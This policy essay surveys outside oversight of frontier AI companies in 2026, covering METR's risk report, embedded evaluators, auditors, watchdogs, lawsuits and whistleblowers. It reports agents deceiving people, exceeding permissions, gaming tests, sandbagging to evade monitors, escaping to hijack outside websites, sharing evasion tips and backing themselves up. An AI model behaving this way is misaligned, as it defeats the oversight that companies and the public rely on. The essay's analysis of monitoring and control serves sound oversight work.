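METR went further in May 2026, when it published its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole for the risk that it might lose control of its AI, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, described the work as a pilot.

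The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered its questionnaire, which covered private matters such as how they used AI agents in their own work. This was better than reviewing a company's own report because METR chose the questions. METR also didn't have to wait for a launch, so it could study models the public had never used.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. To find out, it examined what agents were able to do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists evidence from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and from incidents of misbehaviour found in public documents, METR's own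 tests and private reports by the companies.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

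METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied, and someone could disable or fool it.

METR still had to trust the companies on several important points. It thought reading a model's written reasoning was likely to expose bad behaviour, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. It relied on them to describe their monitoring and to disclose embarrassing incidents. METR tested monitoring from the inside at Anthropic, but its list of evidence includes no similar test at the other three. If a company had left out an incident or a model,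 METR might not have known. The report probably belongs between Levels 1 and 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because METR looked at whole companies but took a good deal on trust.

The headline findings also describe all four companies together, so a customer couldn't use them to learn which company had the weakest monitoring. The pilot therefore did little to provide the comparisons that make outside audits attractive.

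The Hugging Face break-in came less than two months after the report. METR had publicly warned of this kind of danger, but it had no authority to make OpenAI act.

### Are there enough auditors?

The four-company pilot required one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, and there are few others like it. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

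The shortage continued into November. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people had the right skills for a strong system such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, which would let auditors see models in advance and question the companies. Training more people may take longer than many supporters realise, and AI companies are competing for the same people. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, whose pay universities can't match.

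Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways around this. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biological weapons or computer security. Large accounting firms could team up with small AI evaluators, and academics could work on audits part-time after some extra training. Because many experts own shares in AI companies, they would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

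Distrust accounts for part of the shortage. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in the dangers of AI. If politicians rule out the most experienced evaluators, the pool shrinks further. Auditors might also turn down the riskiest models for fear of an expensive lawsuit, so Brundage and colleagues favour narrow legal protection for those who follow good practice.

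This objection is strongest against the higher levels. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover the lower levels if it drew on people from outside AI safety. It couldn't yet provide the highest levels to every developer. Embedded evaluators and government testers would also have to come from the same small group of experts, so it makes sense to concentrate those experts on the few most advanced companies.

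Extra staff won't help much if their methods are out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose automating as much checking as possible and having people examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year.

### What would they audit against?

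An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that took decades to develop. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no agreed criteria of that kind. Existing laws leave most of the detail to the companies. An auditor could assess a company against its own policy, but then a company with low standards would pass more easily.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has published AEF-1, an early standard for how evaluators should work. For example, their pay must not depend on their findings, and they should disclose conflicts of interest. But the standard doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

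The lack of a standard is a serious problem, but auditors could still do useful work without one. They can check whether a company tested the version it released, or whether it left unfavourable results out of its report, without a theory of acceptable risk. But the company has to make claims specific enough to check. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards were often vague, which is one reason outsiders had mostly measured models instead of verifying what companies said about them.

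Detailed standards would also have risks, because companies might learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming safer, and a rule written for this year's models could be useless for next year's. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals and let the methods change. They also mention proposals for governments to decide how much risk is tolerable and for private bodies to work out how to keep risk below that level. That division seems sensible, because how much danger the public should accept is a political question that auditors have no special right to answer.

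Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers.

AI companies may hire auditors before the rules for audits are set. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Their dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. A gap of a few weeks does little harm if the auditors help decide what counts as good enough. It would be worse if each company chose its auditor and then wrote the standards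 the auditor had to apply.

Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is a good one. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would set standards, repeat some audits to check the results, and take away the credentials of auditors who did poor work.

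## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

Internal safety staff see what happens in a company but depend on it for their careers. Outside auditors are freer to criticise, but they mostly know only what the company has shown them. Embedded evaluators are meant to have an employee's access while remaining independent of the company.

Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries that already have on-site inspection. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank, for example, must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas embedded evaluators at AI companies have so far come by invitation.

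### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) starts with the weaknesses of testing a final checkpoint, the version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo specialises in scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. A scheming model could do serious damage while the company was still using it in-house, for example by starting a rogue deployment or tampering with the training of its successor.

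Many risks also depend on a company's habits. Two companies running the same model would get the same test results, even if one answered every alert and the other left alerts unread all weekend.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might contain the program that marked their work. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. So a good score may partly reflect a model's ability to spot the test.

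An embedded evaluator can avoid some of this problem by reading logs of ordinary internal work, which contain no test for the model to recognise, and by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. These methods are only a partial solution. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, when instructed, Astra could deliberately underperform and evade even monitors built to detect that.

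Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the outcome. But Charnock and most of the co-authors work at GovAI, a policy research organisation, and they had published much the same argument eight days earlier.

### What working on site adds

If a company sent outside evaluators a copy of its internal systems, they would struggle to tell whether the copy matched the original, which changes all the time as staff give models new tools and permissions. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a monitoring flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

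Evaluators inside the company can also ask follow-up questions more easily. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they asked how the company had compiled the data they were studying, then requested a fuller set of transcripts. A remote evaluator could do the same, but each request for sensitive material would take longer. Evaluators who stay can also test whether a fix works. If something goes wrong, they already have a contract, an account on the system and some idea of where to look.

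Charnock and colleagues also think on-site access is safer for the company's secrets. Remote testing can mean sending credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights or plant a hidden flaw. On site, the company can make evaluators use its own computers and keep the most sensitive work in a secure room.

Apollo Research argues that although developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, detecting scheming requires skills that aren't needed to build products. An organisation that visited several developers could gather those skills. This depends on outside assessment of training runs becoming normal, since evaluators couldn't compare developers if only one company cooperated.

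Apollo also suggests that a company could support a claim without revealing its secrets by letting an outsider inspect sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. Companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to game the tests.

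If Cotra is right, an evaluator's verdict is an expert opinion that other experts might reasonably dispute, and they would need the evidence to do so. The right of evaluators to publish would then be about as important as their access, though this is not an argument against placing them inside the company.

### What companies have to fear

The most obvious worry is that evaluators will leak trade secrets. They might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or pick up know-how useful to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what evaluators do, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. With restrictions this strict, evaluators might leak less than employees, who can sometimes move straight to a rival.

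However, some of these precautions would remove what makes the arrangement useful. Staff may tell an evaluator over lunch about a concern they have never raised with management. Escorting evaluators everywhere and seating them on another floor will protect the company's secrets, but it will also reduce their informal conversations with staff.

Companies also worry about what evaluators might uncover. A court could demand the evaluators' records, just as one made Capital One, an American bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the arrangement is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will mostly have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because assurance is worth little if it can only be favourable. But they also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such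 a clause would be a mistake, because a company could host evaluators for the good publicity and end the visit if it disliked the findings.

Embedding evaluators also takes time and money. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. The company has to provide equipment and staff time too, although much of this is similar to onboarding a new employee.

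### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: scope, information, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation. For scope, they recommend starting with the risks of internal AI use, particularly in three areas.

Embedded evaluators can examine how a company monitors its internal agents. Running the best monitors on everything is expensive, so companies tend to use cheap ones widely and save the strongest for activity that looks risky. An evaluator can check whether the rules for sorting activity send dangerous work to a weak monitor, or to none. Monitoring may cover nearly all activity and still miss the most dangerous work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic went unmonitored, yet the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face break-in lacked the monitors that might have caught it.

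Evaluators would also check how accurate the monitors are and whether people act on the alerts. METR found that letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour it caught from 52 to 80 per cent, so it matters a good deal whether that reasoning stays readable and honest. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

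Evaluators could also test security controls, which matter because monitors sometimes fail. An evaluator could tell a capable model to try to break out of one of the company's real sandboxes, then time how long it took anyone to notice. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. An evaluator could find out what the others are doing and whether they have passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require.

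Alignment is the last of the three. Evaluators would look for deception and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They would test each model throughout its lifecycle and consider whether today's training methods are likely to work on more capable models.

Evaluators need information from the company's systems, documents and people. Charnock and colleagues want them to have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell the evaluators the reason.

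They recommend a continuous presence, because a report on a monitoring system can go out of date within weeks. Evaluators who are always there also don't have to wait for an invitation. A serious incident or a major change should trigger a targeted investigation. If a company can't host evaluators continuously yet, it should allow periodic visits that can be extended if they find something to investigate.

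The company and the evaluators should agree on terms before the work begins, covering access, security, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection. Otherwise they could end up negotiating over publication after the evaluators have found something embarrassing.

Charnock and colleagues want a detailed public report at least every three months, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet dealt with. The company would see the report first and have a narrow contractual right to redact sensitive material. The evaluators would keep editorial control over the report's conclusions and say whether the redactions affected them.

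A named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response to evaluators' concerns. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company should also publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. As embedded evaluation matures, evaluators should be able to take the worst unresolved cases to a government body.

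Under these recommendations, an evaluator who discovered that a model was dangerous could tell the responsible executive, then the board, and eventually the public, but could not order a halt. The company would still make that decision, but its board would have a source of information besides its own managers.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Many of the people who might do this work, or supervise it, have set out what they would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce. They signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

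1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to talk to the board without a filter, and to publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process restricted to interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
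4. Companies must not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion. Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that will survive a falling-out.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The condition on retaliation goes further than GovAI's summary recommendations, because it covers money as well as legal risk. An evaluator who knows that a harsh report would put half the office out of work may soften it without any pressure from the company. The condition on several organisations also guards against an evaluator's blind spots, although the shortage of qualified people will make it hard to meet at every company.

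The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers. They reasonably worried that a company might admit a few evaluators and then treat outside scrutiny as done.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In the pledge of 12 September, before the letter, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" and said Anthropic would do so whatever others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge at length, then argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check.

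The evaluators would examine how models are trained, verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The arrangement is weaker than that comparison suggests, because the company could remove the evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

The same day, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

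Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix what the assessors found before they published it. This is sensible for a security hole, because an early report could help an attacker. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's safety tests are poor, because customers may want to know that before the next release.

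### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the private material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company also gave them equipment and workspace.

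*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. It presents this right as narrow, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a right to redact any non-public information, which Anthropic used to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models.

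Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. A big consulting firm may find it harder than a small nonprofit to meet the open letter's rule against other significant business with the company.

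OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations, each with a separate scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The evaluators have described some of the terms themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects further terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

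| Arrangement | Team or timetable | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Risk assessments, with no company veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Anthropic with SecureBio and Accenture | Two further organisations | Less than METR | Less than METR |
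| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions, including of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | First, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
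| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | A report under Transluce's editorial control, subject to redaction; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

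METR has serious access at OpenAI because it can set its own priorities within its assigned training run, the company's largest so far. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role, by contrast, looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator that reports mainly to the company does little to inform anyone else.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish important information that an employee tells its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

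Such a rule makes some sense, because an engineer may be wrong about a system that another team runs, and a stray remark shouldn't become a public finding. But if the engineer is right and the only proof is in a system that Apollo can't enter, OpenAI could keep the fact out of the report by declining to confirm it, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is probably the most damaging restriction, because those models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will study at least one of them, but the public will read only about models OpenAI has released. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. This gives the committee independent evidence about OpenAI's alignment tests, though outsiders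 can't tell how the committee uses that evidence.

### Does this keep the promise?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the access Amodei promised. Its weak point is publication, because a right to redact any non-public information could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman described. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

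Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where ordinary employees can see colleagues discussing their work. Apollo can speak freely only to staff on an approved list. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on candid one-to-one conversations, and an employee with a complaint about a manager would have good reason not to approach the evaluators.

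Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, noting that OpenAI had started it voluntarily and chosen credible partners, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its promises under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord requires much less than Altman promised. Anthropic summarises it as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which OpenAI has plausibly kept. Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI was quietly replacing a strong promise with a weak one.

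OpenAI describes this as a first phase. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

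Starting small with something new is reasonable, and METR's first visit to Anthropic involved one person for three weeks. But Altman didn't promise a pilot, and some of the restrictions have little to do with inexperience. OpenAI could let evaluators talk privately to any willing employee without waiting for an industry standard. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

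## The case for watchdogs, journalists and whistleblowers

Watchdogs can investigate an AI company without its permission. They choose their own subjects, take no fee from the company and can publish a finding the day they confirm it. No contract lets the company redact the result or end the investigation, and because anyone can do this work, the company can't avoid it by picking a friendly reviewer. By contrast, OpenAI can decide which employees Apollo speaks to freely and which models Transluce writes about, because both organisations need its permission to work there.

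### Incidents that outsiders made public

The best evidence for watchdogs is a report that Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and their colleagues published on 4 September 2026, after sharing it first with Reuters. In late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents, they had found a German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), the agents had swapped test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and ways to hide their behaviour. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

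The researchers worked out who owned the agents without help from OpenAI. About half the agents had given themselves names like "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The team published its data, which the programmer Simon Willison turned into a database that anyone could search.

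Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in its report on that incident. That may be true, but OpenAI could have published a separate report.

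Volunteers joined the search and found the first of several further sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September independent researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, lists two later cases that The New York Times reported. Koch and the two co-authors help or speak for whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, but the dates they give are easy to check.

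| Date in 2026 | Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July |
| 4 September | Takeover of the German wiki | Von Arx's team and Reuters |
| By 9 September | Activity on 12 more websites | Independent researchers |
| 23 September | Intrusion into an Australian Medicare site | The New York Times |
| 25 September | Attacks involving US government websites | The New York Times |

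The last two are weaker evidence of outside discovery, since a newspaper can be the first to print something a company has told it.

All of these agents had strayed onto other people's computers. If they had started a rogue deployment inside OpenAI's own systems, a volunteer might have had nothing to find on the public internet. Even on the wiki, the researchers could read the agents' posts but couldn't inspect the systems running the agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* acknowledges gaps in the researchers' understanding of what the agents had done.

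### Scorecards

Unlike METR's Frontier Risk Report, public scorecards rank companies against each other. The best known comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades AI companies twice a year.

For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from testing before release to whistleblower policies, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

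The comments are more useful than the grades. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also noticed that outside testers finished testing an OpenAI model only after a period of broad internal use. They recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins, which events at Hugging Face showed was good advice.

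SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, measure and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in its own index, though its reviewers did their own scoring. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ones would be.

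The institute admits the main weakness, which is that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It couldn't judge how well they protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had been posting on the German wiki for more than a week, and an internal team had already seen an agent get forbidden internet access. The reviewers didn't know about either incident, and the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

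Some of the marking is also open to challenge. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute, although these are only two of the 37 indicators.

### Tracking broken promises

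The Midas Project, a watchdog, compares what AI companies promised with what they later did and publishes the results on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model that acts on a computer may be more dangerous than losing control of a chatbot.

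Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material improvement. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said the old ones still applied, then that Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects the new Deep Think was already running on that model.

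The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for hacking. The Midas Project thinks OpenAI hadn't shown that it had the safeguards against misalignment its own framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said those safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before the release.

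In each case the watchdog got an explanation, but there is little sign of a correction. Its method is still valuable because it needs no secret information and anyone can check the result.

Public scrutiny can also encourage companies to write vague policies. The Midas Project could catch xAI because xAI had named an exact number, and a company with a vaguer policy would have been harder to catch. If companies get bad publicity for breaking clear promises but not for making none, they will learn to write policies too vague to break. Gallagher sees something similar at Anthropic, which kept its detailed policy voluntary and wrote a much thinner one to comply with SB 53.

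### Testing without permission

Outsiders can also test any model that is on sale, but the company can punish them for it. To find out whether ChatGPT would help someone attack a power station, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could then close the researcher's account or sue.

Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers. None fully protected independent testers, and some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

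One proposal is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to shut down the accounts of people who test its models in good faith or take legal action against them. Conventional security researchers already have similar protections. Many software companies promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for such work.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies to adopt the idea. Leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that progress was uneven. Companies often rewarded people for finding security holes, but few encouraged research into whether a model was safe.

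A company might worry that criminals would pose as researchers, but that is a reason to set rules for good-faith testing, not to ban it. A more serious limitation is that a safe harbour only helps with models the public can access, so it doesn't help with prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Lawsuits

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

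Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from other watchdogs and from the companies. It begins with the Hugging Face break-in and press reports of other incidents, such as an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Anthropic had also told potential investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a warning that would be hard for the company to dismiss in court.

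The nonprofits' suit relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. To sue under it, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say AI risks have forced them to divert resources from other work. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. The suit looks unlikely to succeed because, even if a judge agreed that particular hacks were unlawful, halting all frontier development would be a much bigger step. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

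A losing lawsuit can still make facts public, as Kolter's testimony in Musk's case did, if it gets far enough for the companies to hand over documents and their executives to testify.

People who want less restraint can also sue. In September another group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, which they said made their AI subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

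### Whistleblowers

Reuters could report on arguments inside OpenAI because people who knew about them talked. Watchdogs rely on whistleblowers for inside knowledge and can give them an audience that their managers can't ignore.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer also can't use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

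SB 53's whistleblower protections are limited. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify, and contractors don't. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts online. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct to the government, but a company can do many dangerous things with AI without breaking a law.

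Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on X on 8 September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

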